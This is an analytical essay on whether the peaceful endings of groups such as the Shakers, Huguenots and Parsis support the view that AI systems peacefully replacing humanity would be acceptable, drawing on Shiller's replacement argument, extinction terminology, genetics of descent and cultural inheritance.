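# Why peaceful endings of human groups may not license the peaceful ending of humanity

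## The argument from peaceful group endings and the objection to it

Successionism is the view that AI systems should take humanity's place, or that it would be acceptable for them to do so. Peaceful succession is AI taking humanity's place without killing or force. For example, births could fall over several generations while AI systems took on more of the world's work, until the last human beings died of old age.

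Some human communities have ended more or less peacefully, and few people think that anyone did wrong by letting it happen. If a sect or a people can end acceptably in this way, perhaps humanity can too. The obvious objection is that those communities ended while the rest of humanity carried on. Other people remembered them, inherited from them and in many cases descended from them, but no human will be left to do so after the last one dies. The strength of this objection depends on what those other people contributed and whether AI systems could contribute it instead.

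### How groups end without massacre

A group ending is the point at which a community, people or sect has no members left, even if its former members have descendants elsewhere. Many such endings were massacres, which nobody cites as encouragement. The possible precedents for a peaceful end to humanity are groups that ended in one of three gentler ways.

One peaceful way for a group to end is through celibacy. The Shakers, a Protestant sect that came from England to America in 1774, asked all members to give up sex and marriage, so they could grow only by converting adults and taking in children. They numbered several thousand in the mid-nineteenth century. In the 2020s their last active village, at Sabbathday Lake in Maine, had two or three members.

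In assimilation, a group's members or their children merge into a larger population until the group is no longer distinct. Well over a hundred thousand Huguenots (French Protestants) fled persecution in the late seventeenth century. Within a few generations most of their descendants in England, Prussia and the American colonies spoke the local language, married their neighbours and went to local churches.

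Low fertility can also shrink a group. The Parsis, Zoroastrians whose ancestors moved from Persia to India more than a thousand years ago, fell from about 114,000 in the Indian census of 1941 to about 57,000 in that of 2011. Late marriage, few births, emigration and strict membership rules all contribute to the decline. The group still exists but continues to shrink.

None of these is a perfect example of a peaceful ending. The Shakers still have members, the Parsis number in the tens of thousands, and the Huguenots first went abroad because Louis XIV billeted soldiers in their homes. Only the last part of the Huguenots' story was peaceful, but that is the part someone hoping for a peaceful end to humanity would cite.

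### Who holds successionist views

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel described AI successionists as people who see AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if human beings then went extinct. They also think it wrong to restrain AI, or even to align it with human values. This report defines successionism a little more broadly, to include people who would merely find the handover acceptable.

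The most visible organiser is Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who runs symposia on what he calls a "worthy successor". He held one in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025, according to *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) by Émile Torres, a philosopher and persistent critic of the idea. Samuel attended another that September at the New York Academy of Sciences, along with staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI and people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. The guests held different views. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, gave a talk in favour of AI as a mere tool, and some guests were transhumanists, who want to improve human beings with technology and preserve some version of them. But Faggella told Carson that most of the room disagreed with him, and a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he would be fine with humans not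 surviving at all.

The evidence beyond the symposia is patchier. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for not wanting digital minds to take over. Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement for building AI as fast as possible, and has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Vox also lists some investors and executives as supporters, but the evidence is thin: a line in a social media biography, an investment in Verdon's company, and a joking post from Sam Altman of OpenAI. Musk's own position has become less clear. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a larger one). Many people took this as an endorsement of replacement (Torres 2026, *Would the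 Singularity Foment War?*), though Musk did not say what would happen to the bootloader afterwards.

Critics tend to think the view is common inside AI companies. Jaron Lanier, the virtual reality pioneer, has said that he meets many AI workers who believe it would be good to "wipe out people", which is far from peaceful succession. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at these companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs. David Shapiro, a former believer, calls the successionists a small but growing group in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). That seems about right on this evidence, which consists of named individuals, gatherings and anecdotes and doesn't show how many successionists there are in total.

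In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres objects to the label in the title. Torres points to a second camp of people who want to become posthuman by merging with machines or uploading their minds, and who often reject replacement by separately built AIs. Torres places Altman in this camp. Some of its members say that ordinary humans could live on alongside the posthumans. Torres finds that implausible, because the posthumans would have no use for humans and would want the resources, and so thinks the label lets a larger group escape criticism. The worry is fair, but the two camps want different things, and replacement by separate AI systems has had the more explicit philosophical defence.

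### Shiller's case for replacement

That defence predates the symposia. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argued for the Artificial Replacement Thesis. The thesis is that once people can design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than human lives and which use resources more efficiently, humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the resources to them.

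Shiller begins with two assumptions. One is that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in whatever morally relevant ways they wish, including consciousness, emotion, friendship, creativity and religious insight. He knows that consciousness is the contentious item on this list, but he argues for it only briefly: if artificial parts can do the work of neurons, a creature made of them could act just as people do, and there would be considerable pressure to think that it had experiences too.

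The other assumption is that leaving out human vices will be comparatively easy. Evolution shaped people for survival and not for well-being, so they age, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly. A designer need not copy these traits. The argument depends heavily on their being comparatively easy to leave out, since it would fail if the replacement inherited human cruelty.

The moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations where they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. The final clause is there because large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live under a bad policy would mostly never have existed under a good one. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the policy harmed them.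 Yet most people think it wrong to heat the planet for present gain. Shiller turns that conviction into a companion principle, Future Nonmaleficence, which is that people should not improve their own well-being if doing so would reduce the well-being of future generations far more, whoever those generations turn out to be.

His main argument is that anyone who accepts this ban on harming the future must also accept the call to benefit it. If no particular future person stands to gain or lose, then "lowering" future well-being can only mean choosing a world with less of it over a world with more, and benefiting the future means choosing the better of the same two worlds. He adds that most policies with long-lasting effects do some good and some harm in the far future, so a rule that counted only the harms would forbid many sensible policies.

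Land, energy, effort and raw materials are finite, and they would produce far more well-being if used for artificial lives than for human ones. Living people would lose little from the switch. So when the time comes, the beneficent choice is for humanity's children to be artificial.

Because the principle applies only where the sacrifice is small, Shiller attaches conditions to how humanity may end. Nobody may force the end on living people, and he does not ask anyone to commit suicide. It could happen by generational replacement, with artificial progeny in place of biological children, or gradually, with each generation significantly smaller than the last. It would have to be possible in relative comfort. Shiller sees no reason why the last generation must feel anguish or loneliness, since its members would have each other and their artificial progeny for company.

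He claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, but he neither affirms nor denies that it is an obligation. He allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may let people go on having natural children. He also says that a token number of humans could stay on in small communities for the sake of diversity, in which case the species would not go extinct.

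Shiller does not appeal to past groups that ended peacefully. His premises concern well-being, costs and resources, so his main argument would survive even if every comparison with the Shakers or the Huguenots failed. He suggests that, to resist the argument, a sceptic should deny that people can create artificial minds (or know that they have), insist that something in human beings is irreplaceable, or hold that people owe little to future generations. The historical cases could help him only with the claim that a population can dwindle to nothing in relative comfort. They offer some evidence about that, but it matters who was around to look after each group's last members.

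### Terminal and final extinction

Shiller's proposal would end *Homo sapiens* but leave successors, and the phrase "human extinction" tends to blur this outcome with one that leaves no one. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, uses two terms to distinguish them. Terminal extinction is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, whether or not successors exist. Final extinction is that disappearance with no successors. In one of Torres's examples, which is very close to peaceful succession, computer scientists create a population of intelligent machines, and humans then dwindle until none are left. This would be terminal extinction without final extinction.

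Torres also uses the term "normative extinction" for a future in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have, with consciousness as the usual example. Anyone who thinks nothing can have value without consciousness would regard a world of unfeeling machines as no better than an empty one, so successionists who hold this view have their own reasons to care what the successor is like.

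The vocabulary matters because people who want opposite things can endorse the same statement. Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that some futurists count any sufficiently worthy successors as "humanity". By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear forever without human extinction occurring.

The end of a group is neither terminal nor final extinction. When the last Shaker dies, some eight billion people will carry on as before. Anyone who cites the Shakers in favour of peaceful succession therefore has to show that a conclusion about an event that leaves nearly everyone alive also applies to one that leaves no human beings.

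How hard that is depends partly on what makes extinction bad. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Some people think that only the process can be bad, since afterwards nobody exists to be harmed by humanity's absence. They would find little to object to in an extinction without suffering or early death, so for them examples of gentle endings strongly support the argument. Others agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because only the total war prevents all future lives and everything of value in them. For someone who agrees with him, the Shakers and the Parsis can show at most that the process may be gentle. They give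 no direct evidence about the aftermath of human extinction, because other people have survived every group ending so far.

Parfit's comparison doesn't refute successionism, however, because it concerns the loss of all future value, and a successionist expects the machines to produce plenty of value. The comparison is most clearly an objection to final extinction. Whether it is also an objection to terminal extinction depends on what one thinks of the successors.

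### The two arguments, premise by premise

The two arguments below are reconstructions, not quotations. The first sets out what someone who cites past groups would need to claim, and the second sets out what the obvious reply would need to succeed.

The precedent argument is the inference that humanity's end could be acceptable because some groups ended peacefully and acceptably:

1. Some human groups have ended, or are ending, without violence, through celibacy, assimilation or low fertility.
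2. Those endings were morally acceptable, in the sense that nobody wronged anyone by letting them happen.
3. They were acceptable because nobody killed or coerced the members, who lived out their lives and made their own choices about faith, marriage and children.
4. Peaceful succession would share those features.
5. Therefore peaceful succession would be morally acceptable too, unless some further consideration counts against it.

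The disanalogy argument is the objection that those endings were acceptable partly because other people lived on:

1. Each of those groups ended, or is ending, amid a surviving population, meaning people outside the group who live on and can take up what it leaves.
2. The endings were acceptable partly because of that surviving population.
3. Peaceful succession, carried through to terminal extinction, would leave no surviving population.
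4. AI systems could not do for humanity what the surviving population did for those groups.
5. Therefore the acceptability of those endings does not show that peaceful succession would be acceptable.

Both conclusions are fairly modest. The precedents could at best show that it would be permissible for humanity to end peacefully, which is a weaker claim than Shiller's view that it would be good. The disanalogy argument, if it works, removes one reason for thinking peaceful succession acceptable, but it doesn't establish that peaceful succession would be wrong.

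The objection that nobody would be left depends on a claim about AI systems, which is easy to omit because the objection sounds decisive without it. A successionist will answer that the machines would be left, so the critic has to argue, not assume, that machines don't count as somebody. The deeper disagreement is over why the earlier endings were acceptable. The precedent argument holds that the members' freedom and safety were enough, while the disanalogy argument holds that the endings were acceptable partly because other people remained.

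### When a difference defeats an analogy

An argument by analogy starts with cases people already agree on, finds features that a new case shares with them, and concludes that the same verdict applies. Shared features support that conclusion only if they help explain the verdict in the earlier cases. Likewise, a difference defeats the analogy only if it helps explain that verdict.

Suppose a drug has helped twenty patients without harming any of them, and a doctor is wondering whether to give it to one more. The new patient is the only one with red hair, but that difference is irrelevant. The new patient also has failed kidneys, which matters if the first twenty were unharmed because their kidneys cleared the drug from their blood before it could poison them. Nobody had reason to mention kidneys earlier because every patient's kidneys worked.

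A critic of the argument has to show that the survival of other people was part of what made the earlier endings acceptable. Pointing out that nobody would survive the end of humanity is not enough, because it would differ from the end of the Shakers in many ways, including the number of people involved, and most of these differences could be irrelevant to whether it is acceptable.

More precedents would not settle the matter, because any sect, tribe or village is only part of humanity, and other people are still alive when it ends. Without a recorded case in which no one else was left, we can't tell from history alone how much the survivors' presence mattered. This weakens the successionist's argument, since all its evidence comes from endings with survivors. It is also awkward for the critic, who can't produce a peaceful ending that was unacceptable because there were no survivors.

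Suppose that the Shakers had been the only people on Earth and had kept their vows of celibacy. Some people will find that ending sad but permissible, because they think the Shakers' way of life was only ever justified by adults' freedom not to have children. Others will recoil, and may realise that their acceptance of the Shakers' celibacy depended on other people having children. Each reaction is reasonable evidence of what that person believes, but the two reactions differ on the very point in dispute, so citing them is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

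The surviving population had the children whom the celibates did not have, absorbed the Huguenots' grandchildren, bought and copied Shaker work, and could care for people whose own community had grown too small to do so. Some of these roles may have mattered a great deal to whether the ending was acceptable, and others hardly at all. AI systems might be able to fill only some of them. The importance of each role may also differ between the three routes, since a people that assimilates into its neighbours leaves behind much more family than a celibate sect does.

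The precedents might support successionist optimism, have no bearing on it, or undercut it. They support it if the absence of violence and coercion was enough to make the earlier endings acceptable, or if AI systems could take the place of survivors wherever survivors were needed. They have no bearing on it if humanity's end would be so different that we can't use our verdict on the earlier endings to judge it either way. Similarly, if a doctor doesn't know how kidney function affects a drug, she can't use the recovery of twenty patients with working kidneys to predict how a patient with kidney failure will respond.

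The precedents undercut successionist optimism if those endings were acceptable because other people survived, and nothing could replace those survivors. Once the doctor learns that the first twenty patients recovered because their kidneys worked, their recoveries become a reason to withhold the drug from a patient whose kidneys do not. Similarly, the cases of the Shakers and the Huguenots would become evidence that people accept the end of a community on the understanding that others will live on. This conclusion would do the most damage to the precedent argument, but it is also the hardest to establish, because the critic must explain why the earlier endings were acceptable, not merely decline to extend that judgment to humanity. Even then, a successionist could fall back on Shiller's argument about well-being, which does not depend on the precedents.

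## Descendants and genes after a group ends

A group can lose its last member while grandchildren of earlier members still live nearby. Biological descent is the most literal inheritance an ended group can leave to the people around it, and no machine could receive it in the ordinary way. If descent explains why people accept the gentle endings of groups, the disanalogy argument is well supported.

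### Children whom the Parsis do not count

The Parsis have a rule that excludes some of their descendants from the community. In 1908 the Bombay High Court held that Parsi men pass on their religious identity whomever they marry, but that the children of Parsi women and non-Parsi men are not Parsis. Mogul (2026), in *A century-old rule shuts my daughter out of her own community*, describes how the rule affects one boy in Mumbai. His mother is a Parsi, as was his father's mother, and he has had his Navjote, the ceremony that initiates children into the faith. When he turned five, the local Parsi club refused to register him.

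Genetics doesn't justify the rule, since a child gets half of its chromosomes from each parent. Hindustan Times' *Can the great decline of the Parsis be stemmed?* (2026) suggests that if the aim is to preserve the faith and culture, any bias should favour the children of Parsi mothers, because mothers still do more of the child-rearing.

There may be many such children. An article in Quillette (2025) estimates that about half of Parsis marry outside the community. If so, the women who do, about a quarter of the community, are no longer in the official count, and neither are their children. The estimate is rough and comes from an opinion piece, but even half that share would be a lot of people for so small a community.

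The photographer Sooni Taraporevala told Mogul that the Parsis would not go extinct if these children counted. But in *The potential impact of intermarriage on the population decline of the Parsis* (2011), Shroff and Castro projected the size of the Mumbai community under various assumptions about births and intermarriage. They found that accepting the children would have a negligible effect, because the decline comes chiefly from extremely low fertility. Women who marry out presumably have small families too, so there are fewer uncounted descendants than one might expect from the number of such marriages.

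Ramiyar Karanjia, who trains priests in Mumbai, defends the rule by arguing that only peoples who married within their own group have survived in India. He may be right that a looser rule would end the Parsis as a distinct people. According to the Hindustan Times article, extinction is perhaps now guaranteed, "whether via closed doors or open". Keeping the rule would mean the group ends through low fertility, while loosening it would mean the group ends through assimilation, with more of its descendants visible.

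India's Supreme Court may soon loosen the rule, at least for the women themselves. Rediff's *Interfaith marriage no ground to excommunicate Parsi women* (2026) reports the court's view, at a hearing in May, that the right of conscience is a birthright unaffected by marriage. Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case* says the nine-judge bench will probably rule by 18 December 2026. The boy's parents have their own case before the same court. If they win, the community could gain members without any births. Changing a membership rule could not postpone the end of humanity, because a last generation without children would have no excluded children to admit.

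### Two kinds of ancestor

Your genealogical ancestors are your parents, their parents, and so on back. A genetic ancestor is a genealogical ancestor who passed some DNA on to you. The two groups are nearly the same for the first few generations back, and people tend to assume they are always the same.

The number of places in your family tree doubles with each generation you go back, from two parents and four grandparents to about a trillion places after 40 generations. Far fewer people than that were alive, so the same people must fill many of the places, and your tree must overlap with everyone else's. As Hawks explains in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*, the statistician Joseph Chang showed in 1999 that in a population of N people who pair off at random, everyone's most recent common ancestor lived about log₂N generations ago. For a million people, that is about 20 generations.

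Real people mostly have children with someone from nearby rather than with a random partner, and oceans kept some populations apart for a very long time. Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004), in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, therefore built models in which most people stay where they were born and a few migrate in each generation. In the most detailed model, the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive today lived about 3,400 years ago. This doesn't require many long voyages. Olson told Zimmer (2004), in *More on Common Ancestors*, that it is enough for people in one village to occasionally have children with people from the next.

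The identical ancestors point lies somewhat further back. Everyone alive then was an ancestor of either all living people or none of them. Daily Kos' *How many total ancestors do you have?* gives the model's mean date for this point as 2158 BC, assuming fairly high migration. With less migration, the date would be earlier. The population geneticist Graham Coop uses a figure of about 6,000 years ago in a 2019 talk. I would not rely on any exact year, since nobody knows ancient migration rates well, as Rohde and colleagues themselves stress.

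The descendants of an assimilated people eventually stop being a separate set of people. If human beings keep mixing as they have, any Huguenot who still has descendants several thousand years from now will probably be an ancestor of everyone then alive. No one alive today would have living descendants if humanity ended.

### How quickly the DNA thins out

DNA does not spread in the same way, because each child gets only half of each parent's. Coop (2013), in *How many genetic ancestors do I have?*, gives a simple approximation that leaves out the sex chromosomes and assumes that no ancestor appears twice in the family tree.

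You got 22 chromosomes from your mother. Each was a patchwork of the two copies she got from her own parents, and every further generation back adds about 33 more breaks across the whole set. If you trace this DNA back k generations, it therefore consists of about 22 + 33(k − 1) blocks, and you have 2^(k−1) ancestors on your mother's side in that generation. The number of blocks grows by 33 at each step while the number of ancestors doubles, so there are soon too few blocks for every ancestor to have contributed one.

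Ten generations back, there are 22 + 33 × 9 = 319 blocks for 2⁹ = 512 ancestors, or about 0.62 blocks each. Some ancestors supply two or three blocks and many supply none. If the blocks fall at random, the chance that a given ancestor supplied none is roughly e^(−0.62), or 54 per cent. The same sum for other generations gives:

| Generations back (k) | Blocks on one side | Ancestors on that side | Blocks per ancestor | Chance of inheriting nothing from a given ancestor |
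|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 220 | 64 | 3.44 | 3% |
| 9 | 286 | 256 | 1.12 | 33% |
| 10 | 319 | 512 | 0.62 | 54% |
| 12 | 385 | 2,048 | 0.19 | 83% |
| 15 | 484 | 16,384 | 0.03 | 97% |

Coop reports that the approximation matches his simulations, which use real data on how chromosomes break and recombine. In a reply to a reader of *How much of your genome do you inherit from a particular ancestor?* (2013), he puts the chance of inheriting nothing from an ancestor twelve generations back at about 82 per cent, very close to the 83 per cent here.

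A Huguenot refugee of the 1680s lived roughly ten generations before today's adults. Someone who descends from that refugee by a single line is therefore slightly more likely than not to carry none of the refugee's DNA, apart from any on the sex chromosomes or in the mitochondria. A person with several Huguenot ancestors has a better chance of carrying DNA from at least one of them. Even so, when a group assimilates, its members' lines of descent survive much better than their genomes do.

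### Celibates and their relatives

Celibates have no descendants, but most have relatives. If a childless Shaker inherited a particular copy of a gene from her mother, her brother had a 1/2 chance of inheriting the same copy. If he did and has two children, each child has a 1/2 chance of getting it from him, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. The chance that the copy reaches the next generation through him is therefore 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.

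If the Shaker had had two children herself, the chance would have been 3/4, twice the 3/8 her gene copy gets from one brother with two children. A sister who also has two children raises the 3/8 to 39/64, or about 61 per cent. The chance varies between converts, because some already had children when they joined, while others joined along with their brothers and sisters, who then gave up having children too.

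Leaving no descendants is also fairly common. In the same exchange with readers, Coop estimates that about 80 per cent of the people alive tens of thousands of years ago have descendants today. The other fifth have none, and presumably most of them never took a vow.

If all humans stop having children, the brother and sister have none either, and the 3/8 becomes zero. In a slow decline, some gene copies would pass to nieces and nephews for several generations, but none would outlast the final generation.

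### The Neanderthals as a borderline case

The Neanderthals, an entire human population, lived across western and central Eurasia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Another kind of human took over their territory. Their disappearance is therefore the closest known case to the end of a humanity, and recent genetic work has made it clearer what happened to their line.

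Neanderthal DNA still makes up 1 to 2 per cent of the genome of people from outside sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Comparing Neanderthal introgression maps reveals core agreement but substantial heterogeneity* (2025). Most of it dates from interbreeding 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (December 2024) found about 2.9 per cent Neanderthal DNA in very early modern humans from Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in the Czech Republic. Their Neanderthal segments were longer than those in other ancient hunter-gatherers, as expected in people who lived closer to the time of the interbreeding.

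Neanderthals reintroduced to modern humans at least one gene variant that predates the Neanderthals. *Regulation of NAT1 activity in modern humans by a novel phosphorylation site* (2026) traces the return of this variant, an ancestral form of the gene NAT1, to interbreeding around 47,000 years ago. Its frequency now reaches 6.9 per cent in South Asia and 4.4 per cent in Europe.

People have more ancestors than they inherit DNA from. According to Coop's *Where did your genetic ancestors come from?* (2017), everyone alive descends from Neanderthals, though people with a lot of sub-Saharan ancestry have fewer lines of descent from them.

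Evidence from Neanderthal genomes doesn't fit well with the idea that Neanderthals married into modern human families and faded away, much as the Huguenots married into the families around them. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (2026) examined ten individuals who lived between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, when modern humans were already in Europe. If their ancestors had interbred with modern humans, their genomes should contain several stretches of modern human DNA more than one centimorgan long (a centimorgan is a unit of distance along a chromosome). The longest candidate was 0.41 centimorgans, even though one of the ten came from a layer of earth that also held a bone attributed to a modern human.

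Genes passed from Neanderthals into modern humans, but these late Neanderthals show no sign of recent gene flow in the other direction. Perhaps the children of mixed couples usually grew up among modern humans, or perhaps the mixing happened elsewhere and these northwestern groups died out without taking part. Ten individuals from one region aren't enough to show which explanation is right. The two populations had met before. *A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins* (2026) cites an estimate that Neanderthals owed about 5 per cent of their ancestry to much earlier mixing with the modern human lineage.

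Researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared, so a successionist cannot confidently cite them as an example of one kind of human being peacefully giving way to another. Hardly anyone regrets their disappearance, but people today owe their place in Eurasia to it, so this lack of regret is weak evidence that it was acceptable. Machines could look back on the end of humanity with as little regret. The Neanderthals also left descendants, as would a species that changed gradually into another, whereas separately built AI systems would have no human parents.

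### Whether descent matters in itself

Many geneticists expected to find no Neanderthal DNA in living people until the first draft of the Neanderthal genome appeared in 2010. The discovery of interbreeding changed how people thought about the Neanderthals, but it is hard to see how it could have made their disappearance any more acceptable. If violence or hunger killed them, the fact that many people today get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals does not compensate those who died.

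Tasmania is a clearer example. Hawks recounts how British colonisation from 1803 brought diseases that killed many Aboriginal Tasmanians, while colonists and sailors murdered many others and the government forced survivors into camps. Within a century, all the remaining descendants also had British or other foreign ancestors. Many people in Tasmania identify as Aboriginal today and would reject the suggestion that their people ended. But the survival of those family lines does not excuse what the colonists did, so having descendants is not enough to make a group's ending acceptable.

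Genetic continuity doesn't seem to be necessary either. A Shaker who was an only child with no traceable cousins would have almost no chance of passing on copies of her genes through close relatives, but her celibacy looks no less permissible than that of a Shaker with six married sisters. If genetic continuity were what made celibacy permissible, we would expect the two cases to feel different. A critic can fairly reply that both women lived in a world where other people were having children. But that reply depends on the existence of other people, and it would hold even if none of them were related to either woman.

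Genes can also survive when everything else about a people is gone. Scientific American's *Everyone alive may carry DNA from a ‘ghost lineage’ of human ancestors* describes genetic traces, in every living population, of ancestors whom no known fossils account for. Judged by genes alone, these people did far better than the Shakers. But nobody knows what they valued or made, and it would be odd to think their wishes for the future came true because we all carry some of their DNA.

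People can still reasonably care about descent. Mogul writes of being born into a "long, unbroken line of Parsis", and many people want grandchildren or would prefer their own kind to continue. Those wishes matter, and disappointing them is a loss even if everyone agrees to the ending. But Mogul regrets that her daughter can't enter the fire temple or belong to the community, and that regret isn't about genes, since her daughter already has as much of her DNA as any child of hers could have.

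The strongest argument that genes matter morally is that they give each new baby a body and brain that can feel pain, enjoy company and learn a language. After every group ending, the surviving population continued to have such babies, and nobody had to wonder whether the babies would be conscious, whether or not they descended from the group. Shiller assumes that artificial minds could have the same capacities without the genes. If he is right, the loss of human DNA matters much less than it first appears, but it matters enormously if consciousness needs a living body, because then nothing else could produce beings with those capacities.

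Particular lines of descent are harder to defend as important in themselves. Coop considers a distant grandmother from whom he happens to have inherited no DNA, and finds the lack of a genetic link "largely irrelevant". He says she was still his ancestor and had a profound influence on her son, who helped shape later generations. She could have had much the same influence on an adopted son.

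## Work, customs and values taken up by outsiders

A Shaker with no children could still leave a chair, a song or a well-trained apprentice to people unrelated to her. People who say that an ended group "lives on" usually mean this kind of inheritance, more than the group's genes. It is also the kind that machines could most plausibly receive. But some of what a group leaves behind passes to strangers far more easily than the rest.

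### What a recipient has to do

Outsiders have to do the least to preserve objects and property. They can keep a chair dry and not throw it away without knowing who made it or why. Skills require more because someone has to use them, and much of a skill is tacit, meaning that people can't fully write down what they know how to do. A beginner has to watch an expert and make mistakes in front of them. If the last weaver dies without an apprentice, her loom and a manual may not be enough for an outsider to learn to weave as she did.

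An institution such as a school or a court needs staff, money and usually some legal authority. It can outlive its founders and come to serve quite different people. Practices such as a language or a way of singing survive only while people keep them up, mostly together, so a language can disappear even if all its last speakers have thriving grandchildren.

Beliefs are the hardest to pass on, because the recipient has to both understand and accept them. A historian may explain Shaker theology better than most Shakers could and still think it false. That historian preserves a record of the belief without coming to hold it.

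### What outsiders kept from the Shakers

Sister June Carpenter of Sabbathday Lake died on 3 November 2026, aged 88. According to WGAN's *One of the Few Remaining Shakers Dies in New Gloucester at 88* (2026), the community now has two full members, Brother Arnold Hadd and Sister April Baxter, who joined in 2025, and one novice, Mac Imes, who joined in 2026. The Shaker movement, now reduced to these three people, once had 18 communities, by the Sun Journal's count.

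Outsiders have kept much of what the earlier Shakers made, without having to accept their belief in celibacy. Museums and collectors preserve the furniture, and manufacturers copy it. The Shakers also sold large quantities of garden seeds in small paper packets, and gardeners still buy seeds that way.

Outsiders have taken up the music less widely. The Shakers wrote more than 10,000 songs, and one of them, "Simple Gifts", became famous after Aaron Copland used its tune, without the words, in his 1944 ballet *Appalachian Spring*. Most of the others are little known. Chris Moore, a musician from Maine who is not a Shaker, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) about one that he had found in a manuscript and that "basically nobody in the world is singing today". He had watched the community sing as a teenager, without instruments or harmonies, so he knew how the songs should sound when he later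 started a group to perform songs from the manuscripts in public.

Some Shaker buildings have new uses. The Shakers of Enfield, New Hampshire, built the Great Stone Dwelling to house celibate brothers and sisters. Enfield Shaker Museum's *2026 Spring Shaker Forum*, a weekend of talks with Hadd as the main speaker, offered guests beds and meals there. A federal agency granted $750,000 to help restore the herb house at Sabbathday Lake for education and cultural events, according to The New York Times' *There Are Only Two Shakers Left* (2024).

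Outsiders have contributed less to the village's archive, the only large Shaker collection that Shakers have always curated themselves. Carpenter was a professional librarian who came to the dedication of the village library in 1988, offered to help with the catalogue and joined the community a year later. Her work made the records much easier for researchers to use. Once there are no Shakers left, outsiders will have to look after the records.

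Outsiders did not take up celibacy, common property or the faith itself, which were most of what made someone a Shaker. The two members whom a writer for Commonweal met in 2017 did not take communion, because they regarded every meal as the Eucharistic feast. Ignorance can't fully explain why so few others live like this, because the Shakers published their beliefs and invited friends to worship with them, and most people who learned about the life politely declined it.

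Occasionally a product leads an outsider to the group itself. Baxter had never heard of the Shaker village until she bought a pack of hard cider and looked up the town where it was made, the Sun Journal reports. She could join because Shakers still lived there. If the village had already closed, she would have had to revive their way of life from documents.

### Huguenot skills in Prussian workshops

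Between 16,000 and 20,000 Huguenots went to Brandenburg-Prussia after 1685, when its ruler, Frederick William, offered them asylum, tax exemptions and help starting businesses. Hornung (2014), in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, asked whether textile workshops were more productive a century later in the towns that had taken in more Huguenots.

He combined two sets of records. Prussian officials kept lists of the refugees in each town, and those for 1700 give names, household sizes and occupations. A government survey of 1802 covers 750 textile manufactories, which were workshops that produced in quantity for distant markets. For most of them it gives the value of the output and raw materials and the number of workers and looms. Hornung then estimated an equation of roughly this form:

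ln(output) = α + β₁ ln(workers) + β₂ ln(looms) + β₃ ln(materials) + φ × (Huguenot share of the town) + other town characteristics + error

Among workshops with the same workers, looms and materials, each extra percentage point of Huguenots in a town's population around 1700 went with about 1.5 per cent more output in 1802 (φ ≈ 1.5). In towns that had any Huguenots, they made up 5.8 per cent of the population on average, which implies an output advantage of roughly 9 per cent over towns with none.

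The same pattern could arise if officials had sent the refugees to towns that already had good prospects in textiles. Hornung therefore needed something that steered Huguenots towards a town but had no other connection with its later textile trade. He used the share of its population that each town had lost during the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, often to plague. Officials tended to settle refugees in depopulated towns, which had vacant houses. Using a method called instrumental variables, Hornung tested whether the differences in Huguenot share predicted by these losses alone go with higher output. He found that they do, with estimates of φ between 1.7 and 3.5.

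This part of the study is less certain than it sounds. Economists usually want the statistic for a predictor's strength to be at least 10, but for wartime losses it is between 3.7 and 5.7 in the main versions of the analysis. It reaches 10 if Hornung treats workshops in the same town as independent of one another, or if he uses the number of Huguenots in textile jobs instead of their share of the population. The data on wartime losses also cover at most 71 towns. Towns that lost people may have recovered in other ways that helped their weavers, although Hornung found no clear link between the losses and a town's earlier size, trade routes or markets.

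A simpler check gives more persuasive evidence that the refugees had not merely happened to settle in promising towns. If they had, tanneries and metal workshops there should have done better too, but among 694 manufactories outside textiles, the Huguenot share made no clear difference to output. The one exception was soap, which Huguenots made for washing wool.

The survey of 1802 does not record who owned the workshops or worked in them, so part of the advantage may belong to the Huguenots' own descendants. But outsiders did learn the trades. Many of the contracts that funded Huguenot manufactories also required the Huguenots to train local apprentices, and a proclamation in Halle urged citizens to apprentice their children to the French.

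Most of the early manufactories failed, often soon after the subsidies ran out, because too few people in Prussia would buy luxury goods. Only one of the 402 textile manufactories with founding dates on a 1769 list was founded before 1700. Smaller workshops took over the failed firms' equipment, and the firms' former apprentices still knew how to use it.

### What became of the churches and the language

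Frederick William also let the refugees form colonies with their own churches and, in larger towns, their own courts and schools. In *Le changement du français à l'allemand chez les huguenots*, Böhm traced how these colonies switched from French to German. In the small town of Strasburg, north of Berlin, colonists were speaking Low German by about 1750 and had completed the switch by the 1770s. French lasted longer in Berlin, where refugees made up 18 per cent of the population around 1700 and the language had prestige at court. The city's Huguenot elite kept French for almost five generations, according to later work by Böhm summarised in *Language shift in the Erlangen Huguenot community*.

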